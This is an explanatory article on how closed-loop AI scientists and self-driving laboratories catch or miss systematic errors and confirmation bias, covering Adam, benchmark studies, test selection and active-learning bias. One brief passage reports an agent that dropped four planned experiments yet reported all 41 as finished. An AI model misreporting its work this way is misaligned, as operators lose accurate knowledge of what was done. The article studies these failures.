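# Error correction and confirmation bias when AI both proposes and tests scientific hypotheses

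## How a closed loop works and which errors it cannot see

In automated science, a closed loop is a process in which the same system proposes hypotheses, tests them and uses the results to choose the next ones. Self-driving laboratories work this way: software plans the experiments, robots carry them out and software interprets the measurements. AI scientists, which use language models to carry out research from the hypothesis to the written report, also run closed loops. The two categories overlap, since some AI scientists control laboratory instruments. In an ordinary research group, a colleague who had no part in an idea may examine the plan or the data and object. A closed loop can run for days without such a colleague, so it matters whether the loop can catch its own mistakes.

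### One turn of the loop

Surveys divide the loop differently. *Autonomous Agents for Scientific Discovery* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2025) uses three phases, while *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists seven steps for a self-driving laboratory. Five operations cover both well enough: the system proposes a hypothesis, chooses an experiment, measures, interprets the measurement and updates its hypotheses.

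*The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) describes a simple case. A robot called Adam studied "orphan" enzymes in yeast, which are enzymes whose genes biologists had not identified. Adam's software searched a logical model of yeast metabolism and gene databases, then proposed a gene for an enzyme. It chose a yeast strain that lacked this gene, and it chose nutrients to add to the growth medium. If the hypothesis was right, the nutrients should affect this strain differently from ordinary yeast. Adam grew both and measured the cloudiness of each sample, which tracks growth, at least every half hour. The software turned the readings into growth curves, estimated how often chance alone would produce such a clear difference, revised the probabilities of the hypotheses and went on to the next experiment. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve hypotheses that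 had no earlier support passed the usual 5% significance test, and the researchers confirmed three of the proposed genes by purifying the proteins and testing them directly.

*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI scientist working on a real instrument. Several language-model agents, each with its own role, studied defects in diamond whose quantum spins respond to microwave pulses. Some agents proposed research questions, and another, acting as principal investigator, rejected 75 proposals in about 30 hours before accepting one. The accepted proposal asked how many calibration measurements it takes to predict the spins' response to any sequence of at most L pulses. The principal investigator agent then proved that the answer is L² + 1, which means ten measurements for sequences of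 up to three pulses.

The first experimental design could not test the new law, because ordinary interpolation would have predicted the same values. The principal-investigator agent rejected it and specified a design in which the two predictions differed. The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria, which the agent had fixed beforehand, but a control failed. Shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount changed the signal when it should not have, so the agent classed the run as inconclusive. Another agent traced the fault to a signal that had risen by 7.6% over the morning and then jumped another 2.9% at 11:48, when somebody switched on the laboratory lights. The agents changed the measuring schedule, kept the same criteria and ran the experiment for another six hours. This time the controls passed, and the measured value (40.0 ± 0.4, in thousandths of a weighted count per shot)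 agreed with the law's prediction of 39.7 ± 1.3, whereas interpolation predicted zero.

A system can keep running even if it skips the last of the five operations, belief updating. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that relied on planning alone spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs.

### From Adam to the systems of 2026

King, who led the Adam project, calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. Its successor Eve (2015) screened compounds for drug discovery and used each set of results to select the next experiments. In 2023 Coscientist connected a language model to laboratory robots for chemistry, and A-Lab used robots to make inorganic materials. A-Lab's corrected paper reports 36 successes among 57 targets, according to *AI for Science in Space* (2026). *A Survey of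 AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) dates the joining of the separate steps to 2024, when The AI Scientist went from an idea to a finished manuscript in machine-learning research, entirely in software. Robin later combined agents for literature search and data analysis to propose biology experiments and revise its hypotheses. In September 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reported that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology had equipped Eve with language models and automated reasoning for closed-loop work on yeast. People still curate data and decide what counts as a satisfactory explanation, as *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* (2026) points out. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect people to keep framing the problems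 and exercising critical judgment.

### Random and systematic error

Random error varies from one measurement to the next and shrinks when a laboratory averages its results. Systematic error shifts results in the same direction each time, so repeating the same method does not reduce it. Self-driving laboratories have many sources of systematic error. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) lists instrument drift, ageing reagents and unobserved confounders. King gives the example of a robot that is commanded to dispense 100 microlitres but dispenses a different volume because its calibration has slipped.

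Let b be the systematic error of a method, σ (sigma) the standard deviation of its random error, and n the number of independent repeats. The average of the repeats misses the true value by b plus the average of n random errors. Square that sum and take its expected value. The cross term disappears, because the random errors have mean zero, and what remains is

expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

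With b = 2 and σ = 5, the numbers are:

| Repeats (n) | Systematic part (b²) | Random part (σ²/n) | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 25 | 29 |
| 25 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 0.01 | 4.01 |

The first 25 repeats are worth running, but the next 2,475 barely improve the estimate and make its confidence interval less likely to contain the true value. At 25 repeats, the standard error of the average is 1. Because the measurements are centered two units from the true value, a conventional 95% confidence interval contains that value about half the time. At 2,500 repeats, the standard error is 0.1, so the interval is a tenth as wide and almost never contains the true value. A loop that treats narrow intervals as strong evidence therefore grows more confident in the wrong number as it collects more data.

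The scatter among the repeats depends on σ, not b, so it cannot be used to detect b. To detect b, the loop needs a measurement with a known answer or a second method with a different systematic error, b′. The phase control in the diamond experiment was a check of the first kind, since the expected change was zero. With two methods, the averages will differ by about b − b′, and a clear difference means that at least one method is off. But if both methods rely on the same faulty calibration or analysis code, b and b′ may be equal, and the difference will then be about zero even if the error is large. This is why a second laboratory can be more useful than thousands of further repeats in the first.

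An undetected error also affects later rounds of the loop. *AEGIS* (2026) explains that when a liquid-handling robot's run fails without an error message, the bad data go into later model updates and choices of experiment.

### Where confirmation bias enters

Systematic error can also arise in the reasoning. Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking, interpreting or reporting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, and it can enter the loop at each of these three steps. A machine that tends to keep its current answer can show this bias even without pride or a career to protect.

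The choice of test comes first. A system may choose an experiment that its hypothesis would pass whether or not it is true, as with the rejected diamond design, or it may choose none. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of language-model agents on tasks from eight scientific domains and maps the reasoning in the step-by-step records, or traces. In 53% of the traces, an agent stated a hypothesis but designed no experiment to test it.

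Bias can then enter when the system interprets the result. In 68% of the traces an agent obtained evidence and went on without using it, and only 26% showed an agent revising a belief because a test had refuted it. The 68% probably overstates confirmation bias, because agents ignored evidence most often (82%) in tasks that only required them to execute a known workflow, where they had little hypothesis to protect, and less often (60%) in tasks built around competing hypotheses. The figures also depend on labelling by a language model, and the agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which newer models have overtaken. Newer models still sometimes disregard evidence, though. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), whose tests included Claude Opus 5.5, agents kept the original answer in 30% of runs after the researchers had reversed the evidence for it.

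*Into the Unknown* (2026) describes an agent running on Claude Fable 5 that left four planned experiments out of its schedule. The agent built its completion check from that schedule, so it reported 41 of 41 experiments finished.

### The case for self-correction

King makes the fullest case that experiments can expose a closed loop's errors. An opponent in business or war may try to mislead the system, but nature, in King's phrase, "is honest". Measurements may be noisy and hard to interpret, but nothing is arranging them to deceive. An experiment therefore has a real chance of contradicting a false hypothesis that makes definite predictions.

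King's next reason is that a robot can log exact times, temperatures, instrument settings, raw data and software versions without extra effort, so anybody can trace a conclusion back to the measurements or run the whole experiment again. Adam's log linked more than 6.6 million growth readings to the relevant hypotheses. A robot can also repeat experiments with little effort. Human scientists have little career incentive to repeat one another's work, and King expects that they will never re-test more than a small fraction of the literature by hand. Eve has already re-tested some published claims from cancer biology, with two experimental teams and different breast-cancer cell lines. The tests gave significant evidence that 43 statements were repeatable and that 22 were reproducible or robust under changed conditions.

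*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) makes a similar argument for medicine. AI would continuously check hypotheses against accumulating results and record the hypothesis behind each result, while scientists chose which experiments to pursue. The review acknowledges that the loop is "still often anecdotal" and that biomedical tests are slow, costly and only partly informative. Zhou and colleagues claim more modestly that agents may reduce human errors and biases.

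The Chinese news report *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a small working example, a Google system that designs molecules and tests them with a liquid-handling robot. In a screen involving the protein myoglobin, the system appeared to have found a better molecule, but a control showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Google's researchers still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robot.

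### The case against

The opposing argument is that a test shares assumptions with the hypothesis it is meant to test, so an error in a shared assumption may never show. The philosophical form of this argument is the Duhem–Quine problem, named after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. It holds that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, only together with assumptions about the instrument, the sample and the analysis. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or any of these assumptions may be wrong. It is worse for a closed loop when the same false assumption goes into both the prediction and the reading of the result, because the two can then agree and leave no discrepancy to investigate.

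Adam's record contains one error that its experiments could not detect, and possibly a second. After the experiments, King and colleagues searched the literature on the 20 genes and found strong earlier evidence for six of the hypotheses. Adam had treated the enzymes in those six as orphans because its gene database was incomplete. No growth experiment could have revealed this, since yeast growth does not depend on what a database contains. The harm was slight, because the hypotheses were true, though not new. The search also turned up a possible error in the biology. Adam had linked a gene called BCY1 to the enzyme glutaminase, and the result was among the statistically strongest of the 20. Chance alone would have produced so clear a growth difference less than once in 10,000 times. But BCY1 already had a known function that could explain the same growth pattern. Repeating the experiment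 would have made the growth difference more certain without strengthening the case for Adam's explanation of it.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) traces the shared assumptions to how developers train language models. Journals publish successes and leave out failed experiments and unwritten laboratory knowledge, such as which measurements tend to be artefacts. A model trained on journals therefore learns little about when to abandon an idea. Training on human preferences then pulls different models towards the same consensus. To test this, Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four companies for new hypotheses that would extend published papers. On a set of materials-science papers, answers from different companies' models were nearly as similar (0.64 on a scale where 1 is identical in meaning) as repeated answers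 from one model (0.72). Drawing ten hypotheses from ten different models, instead of all ten from one model, raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. They infer that consulting more AI systems is unlikely to supply the correction that scientists get from critics and replication attempts. The inference is plausible, but the experiment measured similarity between proposals, and models that propose similar ideas could still make different mistakes when they read data.

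Bisht and colleagues also write that current agents have no mechanism for feeding physical results back into the computational models behind their predictions. The diamond study is partial evidence against this, since its agents responded to a physical anomaly, but they revised the measuring procedure and left the law unchanged. Bisht and colleagues answer the objection that human scientists are biased too by saying that the fair comparison is with science as a whole, including its peer review, replication and rival groups, rather than with a single researcher.

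King concedes that a robot can repeat a systematic error "with exceptional precision" and that a defect in shared software can produce the same artefact in several laboratories. King proposes building in independence through separate modules for proposing and accepting hypotheses, models that start from different data and assumptions, and measurements that rest on different physical principles. Bisht and colleagues doubt that today's language models can supply that independence, because critic agents can only choose among ideas that the underlying model already tends to produce. They cite Ríos-García and colleagues, who found that the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in task success and the software around the model for 1.5%.

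## Stating hypotheses and choosing tests that could refute them

A closed loop can catch some errors before it measures anything. In the diamond experiment, an agent could reject the first design because it had compared the rival predictions before the run. Adam's software did not compare rival predictions for BCY1. If it had listed the gene's known function as a rival explanation, the growth test would have looked like a poor choice, because it could not distinguish that explanation from the hypothesis being tested.

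A loop can make this comparison at every turn:

1. State the hypothesis precisely enough to give a definite prediction.
2. List its rivals, including dull ones such as "there is no effect" and "the instrument has drifted".
3. For each experiment the system could run, write down what every hypothesis predicts and which result would refute it.
4. Run the experiment on which the predictions differ most, relative to the measurement error.

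A system has to write down its predictions before it sees the data, because it can make them fit data it has already seen. Human scientists preregister studies for the same reason.

### Wason's puzzle and the reply to it

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason tested how people choose tests for their hypotheses. He showed 29 participants the triple 2-4-6 and told them it obeyed a hidden rule. They proposed further triples, and the experimenter answered yes or no to each. The rule was "any three increasing numbers", but 2-4-6 suggests something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two". A participant who guessed this might try 8-10-12, hear yes, try 20-22-24, hear yes again, and become confident in the wrong rule.

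Both of those tries are positive tests, because the participant's hypothesis predicts a yes. A negative test is a case for which the hypothesis predicts a no, such as 1-2-3. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises Wason's results. Six participants announced the correct rule at their first attempt, and 21 found it eventually. Those who were right first time had run 1.79 negative tests for every positive one, while the others had run 0.24.

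Psychologists took this as evidence of confirmation bias. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha replied that a positive test can refute a hypothesis too, if the true rule is narrower than the hypothesis. Suppose the participant believes "any increasing numbers" and the true rule is "even numbers going up by two". Now 1-2-3 is a positive test, the answer is no, and the hypothesis is dead. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, set out all the cases:

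| The hypothesis, compared with the true rule | Tests that can refute it |
| --- | --- |
| Too narrow | Negative only |
| Too broad | Positive only |
| Partly overlapping | Either kind |
| No overlap | Either kind |
| Identical | None |

Wason's puzzle belongs in the top row, which is why positive testing did so badly there. A scientist can't tell which row applies without knowing the true rule. If the hypothesis is too narrow, a loop that runs only positive tests will never reveal the error. Software that identifies crystals takes this risk when it checks a measurement only against the expected crystal.

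### Scoring a test before running it

Expected information gain does without the labels "positive" and "negative". It scores a test by how much the result should reduce uncertainty about which hypothesis is right. Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. If the hypotheses h have probabilities p(h), then

H = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h)

Two equally likely hypotheses give 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. For a test x with possible results y,

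expected information gain = H before the test − Σ p(y | x) × H after result y

The sum is the average remaining uncertainty, with each result weighted by its probability. For example, the rule for 2-4-6 could be A, "even numbers going up by two", or B, "any increasing numbers", each with probability one half.

| Test | A predicts | B predicts | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-10-12 | Yes | Yes | 0 bits |
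| 6-4-2 | No | No | 0 bits |
| 1-2-3 | No | Yes | 1 bit |

The triple 6-4-2 is a negative test of A, but it can't distinguish A from B because both rules exclude it. The triple 1-2-3 can, because it is a negative test of A and a positive test of B. A triple is useful for choosing between the two rules only if they disagree about it, as in step 4 of the procedure.

If the experimenter randomly gives a wrong answer one time in ten, the information gain from testing 1-2-3 falls to 0.53 bits. The formula doesn't account for systematic error unless one of the hypotheses is that the instrument is biased.

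It also compares only the hypotheses on the list. Suppose the true rule is "increasing even numbers", which is neither A nor B. The test 1-2-3 returns no, which eliminates B and raises A to 100%, even though A is also false. Testing 2-6-20 would have shown that A is false, but the system has no reason to try it once A is at 100%.

Real problems rarely come with a complete list of hypotheses and a probability for each. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) still uses disagreement between hypotheses to choose experiments, but without the probabilities. A small language model proposes candidate mechanisms in batches until new batches stop changing the mix of candidates. A larger model then picks a main hypothesis and some alternatives, and identifies regions where an experiment might distinguish them. While confidence in the leading candidate is low, the system runs the experiment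 on which the candidates' predictions differ most. Once confidence passes a threshold, it switches to experiments that help estimate the candidate's parameters precisely. The system sets the confidence by refitting the candidate on resampled versions of the data, and lowers it if the fits disagree.

Using GPT-4o-mini as the main model, the system recovered 67.6% of the laws in NewtonBench, a set of physical laws altered so that a model cannot recite them from memory. It also recovered 35.1% of the rate laws in a new set of enzyme tasks and 31.1% of the gene networks in another. It needed between a fifth and a half as many experiments as the strongest competing methods. But the simulated experiments had no measurement noise, so the results show that choosing experiments on which the candidates disagree reduces the number needed when measurements are reliable. If an instrument drifted, the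 system could eliminate the right candidate at the point where the choice matters most.

### Language models at Wason's puzzle

Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models a harder version of the puzzle. Each game began with a triple that fitted four different rules, any of which could be the hidden one. For example, −9, 55, −71 is all odd, has its largest number in the middle, mixes signs and contains a multiple of three. On each of up to 45 turns, the model stated a guess, proposed a triple and was told whether the triple fitted the hidden rule. Every model played 80 games. Software turned each guess into code and checked whether the proposed triple fitted it. These checks gave the ratio of negative tests, where the triple didn't fit the model's guess, to positive tests, where it did.

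The comparison covered eleven models, counting each of the three Qwen3 models twice, with reasoning on and off. All eleven ran more positive than negative tests, with negative-to-positive ratios between 0.14 and 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 78% with a better prompt. Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often.

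However, switching on reasoning mode raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's success rate from 23% to 34%, while its ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.19. The same happened with the other two model sizes. Reasoning seems to have helped these models think of better rules, or learn more from the answers, without helping them choose better tests.

Two prompts borrowed from studies of people did change which triples the models tested. "Think in opposites" instructs the model to take one property of its last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. With "Dual goal", the model has to find two rules at once, named DAX and MED, where MED covers every triple that DAX excludes. A triple that gets a "no" is then a MED, so it is an example of a rule the model is looking for. Across the six models that reasoned before answering, the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. For the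 largest Qwen3 model, thinking in opposites raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.54 and success from 41% to 61%.

The prompts had much less effect without reasoning. Average success for those five models rose from 19% to 25% with the opposites prompt and fell to 13% with the dual-goal prompt. The models wrote only about 7 to 14 tokens per turn at baseline, which may have been too few to work out an opposite.

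Jhaveri and colleagues also trained small Qwen3 models on the models' own answers to the opposites prompt, then tested them without the prompt. The trained models did about as well as the prompted ones, and some of the improvement carried over to a different puzzle, in which the player works out which objects switch on a machine.

These games favour negative testing because most of the hidden rules are broad. The ratio is therefore a fair measure of good testing in these games, but a poor one for a laboratory whose hypotheses tend to be too broad.

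Bertolazzi and colleagues allowed for this by checking on every turn how the player's guess related to the true rule. Their puzzle uses categories instead of numbers. For example, a player might see three vertebrates when the hidden category is "animals". The player would then have to propose something like a beetle to learn that "vertebrates" is too narrow. Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of them and GPT-OSS-120B 68%, while the best model without extended reasoning won 41%. The stronger reasoning models also chose better tests in this study. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning. This result is compatible with that of Jhaveri and colleagues, who switched reasoning on and off within one family of models, while Bertolazzi and colleagues compared models that also differ in size and training.

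In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point guessed a rule about spelling, such as "all the words start with a". Good tests could rule out such a guess but could not supply "animals" as a replacement.

### Where the hypotheses come from

A language model draws the rival hypotheses and their starting probabilities largely from the published literature. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) estimates how much this literature overstates hypotheses' success. The "null result gap" is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true. For psychology, Chauhan sets the first share at 92% and the second at 36%, the proportion of findings that held up when a large collaboration repeated 100 studies. This gives a gap of 0.56. The estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. All three are rough, partly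 because a true finding can fail to replicate.

A gap of this size would distort both the choice of test and the reading of its result. Suppose a loop gives a published hypothesis a probability of 92% when 36% would be right, and a test then produces a result that is five times as likely if the hypothesis is false. By Bayes' rule, 92% falls to 70%, whereas 36% would have fallen to 10%, so the loop keeps working on a hypothesis that it should have dropped. The loop may never run the test at all, because a decisive test has an expected information gain of only 0.40 bits at a probability of 92%, compared with 0.94 bits at 36%. Publication bias thus makes the tests that a loop most needs seem not worth the money.

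Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the claim that self-control runs down with use. Many positive studies appeared before a large preregistered replication found little support for it in 2016. A system that retrieves only the earlier papers could propose the idea again as promising. Chauhan also argues that an AI scientist multiplies the bias by 2.18 as it retrieves papers, writes summaries and scores ideas. Nobody has measured that figure in a working system. It is the product of three assumed multipliers (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2), which Chauhan chose guided by studies in neighbouring fields.

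The evidence is better on which hypotheses models propose. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 models propose hypotheses for research puzzles taken from 121,640 preprints. The human authors predicted no effect in only 0.8% of the preprints, and every model did so far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors proposed such a null hypothesis, none of the models did. The human authors may have had preliminary results that the models could not see, but the difference remained when the models received each paper's introduction or could search the web.

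An operator can partly fix this by requiring every list of rival hypotheses to include "no effect". It is harder to write a rule that identifies which effects a field expects, and so whose absence would be surprising.

Bisht and colleagues found that models from different companies propose nearly the same ideas, so they expected little help from consulting more models. Bao and colleagues found similar uniformity among the 19 models without reasoning, but the ideas of the seven reasoning models were as varied as those of the human authors. A loop that draws rival hypotheses from several reasoning models may therefore get a broader list than Bisht and colleagues expected. That list could still be incomplete, and using several models would not remove a bias that they all learned from the same journals.

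Letting a model choose among the ideas adds another bias. The models that Bao and colleagues used as judges rated nearly every idea in the upper middle of the scale, whereas experts marked weak ideas down harshly. Two of the model judges also rated AI ideas as more novel than the authors' own ideas (6.67 against 4.36 on a nine-point scale in one case).

The scientific literature may be becoming a worse source of null results. Across 39 million papers in medicine and social science, Bao and colleagues found that the share of abstracts with at least one null statement was rising before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and has fallen since. They cannot tell whether AI caused the change, but either way, the newer papers will give models fewer null results to train on.

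### What agents do with the answer

A well-chosen test is wasted if the system ignores the result, as agents often did in the runs by Ríos-García and colleagues. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the 619 annotated runs. That figure includes runs in which an agent did so only once.

In 71% of the traces, the agent never updated a belief. Some of those agents may have started with the right answer and had nothing to update, but that would not explain why agents ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7% of traces. A language model labelled the traces, and its labels matched those of human experts 95.7% of the time on a sample of 25.

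Ríos-García and colleagues then gave the agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps raised the success rate on tasks with a known workflow. On harder tasks, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, the agents improved only when they received almost the entire solution. Their success on these harder tasks was also erratic, with a less than 10% chance of succeeding in all four attempts.

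These agents ran on older models, but several related tests cover newer ones. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) put agents, including some running on Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, in an invented universe whose workings they had to discover. In the main condition, the agents had the evidence for an average of 5.0 of the test's building blocks but grounded only 2.9. When they had complete evidence, they gave up an old assumption more readily than they proposed a new idea to replace it.

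*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on evidence that conflicted with their predictions. The researchers first asked each model for a prediction, such as the direction of a link between a gene and a trait. They then presented results that pointed the other way and asked for a hypothesis, which other models criticized over three rounds. Only 0.6% of the answers at this level of the benchmark earned a perfect score, and 46.8% of the 94 submitted hypotheses earned no credit for novelty.

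The 0.6% figure makes the models look worse than they are, because a perfect score requires sound use of evidence, good reasoning and a novel, testable idea together. GPT-6 Astra averaged 72.8 out of 100, compared with 51.0 for the much older GPT-4.1. At the other levels, which covered data checking and analysis, Huang and colleagues also found that agents recognised a limitation and then left it out of their conclusions. Newer models seem to handle evidence against their hypotheses better, but an operator still cannot assume that a result has changed the system's conclusions.

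### Recording each change of belief

One response is to make the system record its hypotheses and justify any change in its confidence. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, which reported the agent that never updated its beliefs, describes a set of tools for this called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent registers each hypothesis with a starting probability and a written reason. It can change the probability only by attaching a piece of evidence and certifying that the result is trustworthy. It can declare a hypothesis supported only if the probability is 0.8 or above, and refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. The software adds every step to a log that nobody can overwrite.

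The log of one run shows the agent testing explanations for how atoms arrange themselves in a family of crystals. The agent gave a textbook mechanism a probability of 0.50, which fell to 0.14 after the evidence came in. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, and when that fell to 0.18, it looked elsewhere for an explanation.

The contrast with the planning agent's 0% is less impressive than it looks, because the analysis counted uses of a belief-recording tool that only the other agent had. The log also depends on that agent's judgement, because the agent certifies its own evidence and states its own probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) introduces a simulated environment, ProteinWorld, for checking such probabilities against those Bayes' rule would give.

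It is more worrying that every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. We can't tell from the log whether the agent gave high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them or tested those hypotheses too weakly. Because publication bias can inflate starting probabilities, it would be wise for an operator to reserve some experiments for trying to refute the hypotheses the agent rates highly, even when the expected gain looks small.

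Other designs leave less of the judging to the agent. *EvoBelief* (2026) validates a hypothesis only with data from a later, independent episode, so the data that suggested the hypothesis cannot also confirm it. It also discards results caused by software faults, such as a failed connection. *EvoSCM* (2026) keeps a population of rival causal models and checks every revised model against all earlier evidence, so a revision that explains the latest result must still fit the older ones.

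Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, measured whether such bookkeeping improves the science. Their system, EpiCompass, keeps a tree of hypotheses and re-checks each one against every experiment so far, marking each result as support, conflict or neutral. It shows the agent the whole tree before accepting a final answer. On NewtonBench with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the number of runs in which the agent noticed conflicting evidence but kept its belief fell from about 38 of 243 (15.7%) to 23 (9.5%). The share of laws it recovered rose from 46.6% to 60.9%.

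Instructing the agent to attempt a refutation was less dependable, as a badly designed falsification test can lead a good model to abandon a correct answer. Yu and colleagues also tested Popper, an earlier system that runs falsification experiments on the agent's current hypothesis before the agent submits an answer. On the enzyme tasks, Popper raised accuracy from 64.2% to 75.3% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but lowered it from 87.7% to 70.4% with the stronger Gemini 3.7 Flash.

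Ríos-García and colleagues based their claim that the software around a model hardly matters on a comparison of two general-purpose frameworks, neither of which made the agent track its beliefs. Their 1.5% figure therefore does not apply to designs like EpiCompass. On NewtonBench, EpiCompass added between 5.6 and 15.3 percentage points, depending on the model, while the plain agent's score varied by 28.8 points across models. Belief tracking is therefore worth including, though the choice of model still matters more.

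It helps outsiders only if the developers release it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems, most of them built for computational work. Of these, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or trace logs needed to reproduce a run.

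## What goes wrong when the loop collects its own data

A loop that chooses its own experiments also chooses the data it learns from. Early results influence which experiments it runs later, so a wrong idea at the start can prevent it from running the experiments that would correct that idea. This can happen even if the instruments work perfectly and the software reads every result correctly.

### Two ways of choosing the next experiment

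Active learning means letting a model choose the data on which it will train. In the common pool-based form, the loop starts with a pool of candidates, such as a list of untested compounds, and repeats four steps:

1. Train the model on the results so far.
2. Score each untested candidate by how much its result should improve the model.
3. Test the candidate with the highest score.
4. Add the result to the training data.

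The score is often the expected information gain, computed for the model's parameters instead of a short list of rival hypotheses.

Bayesian optimisation looks for the conditions that give the best result. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, describe the usual version. After a few initial experiments, the software fits a surrogate model, which predicts the result at every untested setting and gives each prediction a standard deviation. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, a flexible model that assumes similar settings give similar results. The loop then runs the experiment with the highest expected improvement, adds the result to the data and refits the surrogate. If f(x) is the true result at setting x,

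expected improvement at x = average of max(0, f(x) − best result so far)

where the average runs over the values of f(x) that the surrogate considers possible. Suppose the best result so far is 10. A setting with a predicted result of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected improvement of 0.54. A setting with a lower prediction, 9, but a standard deviation of 3 has an expected improvement of 0.76, so the loop tries that one. A similar rule found conditions for growing carbon nanotubes quickly in about 100 experiments, while varying the temperature and three gas settings.

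### Unrepresentative data

Both methods concentrate on unusual cases. If a loop searches for good catalysts and 40% of the materials it tests work well, that figure does not estimate the share of good catalysts in the pool, because the loop picked materials it predicted would work.

The model's measured accuracy is also misleading. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, found that a model's average error on actively chosen points tends to overstate its error on the whole pool, because active learning picks hard cases. Only two of the 15 highly cited papers they checked that applied active learning to images mentioned this bias, and neither corrected it.

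Their correction gives less weight to the points that the loop was most likely to pick. Suppose the pool has N candidates, the loop tests M of them, and it picked the m-th one with probability q. The error on that candidate then gets the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

The term 1/((N − m + 1)q) is the ratio of the chance of picking the candidate at random to the chance the loop gave it. For example, suppose the loop tests ten candidates from a pool of 100. Its first pick gets a weight of 0.18 if the loop had a 10% chance of choosing it, ten times the random rate, and a weight of 4.6 if that chance was 0.2%. The average of the weighted errors is an unbiased estimate of the model's error on the pool, provided the model was not trained on the same points.

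The correction fails if some candidates had no chance of being selected. A loop that always tests the highest-scoring candidate gives all the others a probability of zero, and weighting can't make up for data the loop could never have collected. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random in a small fraction of rounds, which gives every candidate some chance.

The weights are also more useful for judging a model than for training one. They improved the fit of a linear regression but made neural networks slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues explain that a neural network tends to fit its training data too closely, which makes its error look too small, while the hard cases make its error look too large. These two biases partly cancel, so removing only the second, as the weights do, can leave the network worse off.

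### A model of the wrong form

Weights cannot correct a model that has the wrong shape. Suppose a reaction's yield has two peaks, 60% at 300 °C and 80% at 700 °C, but the loop's model allows only one. The loop starts with runs at 250, 300 and 350 °C and gets yields of 36%, 60% and 36%, which fit a single bell-shaped peak exactly. The model then predicts almost no yield at 700 °C. The prediction also has very little uncertainty, because a one-peak curve cannot rise again, so the expected improvement there is close to zero.

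The loop keeps running experiments at 290, 300 and 310 °C. Its residuals, the gaps between measured and predicted yields, are no larger than the measurement noise, because the loop measures only where the model is right. Each run increases the model's confidence in its predictions, but the loop never tests 700 °C.

A Gaussian process is less rigid, since its uncertainty grows with distance from the data, but it can also get stuck. Wakabayashi and Otsuka illustrate this with a test function that has several peaks. The search stayed near one of the lower peaks until the researchers raised the prior mean, the value the surrogate predicts where it has no data. The next experiment moved near the highest peak. One remedy is to draw a new prior mean each round, at random between the lowest and highest results so far. A laboratory that did this grew high-quality strontium titanate films in 44 runs.

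A loop that seeks information instead of high yields can make the same kind of mistake. If a relationship is a straight line, the most informative places to measure are the two ends of the range, because they fix the slope most precisely. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², for x between 0 and 10. The loop measures 0 and 100 at the two ends and fits the line y = 10x, which leaves no residuals. At x = 5 the line predicts 50, but the true value is 25. Over the whole range, the line's mean squared error is 333, compared with 56 for the best possible straight line. Further runs at the ends would not reduce this error.

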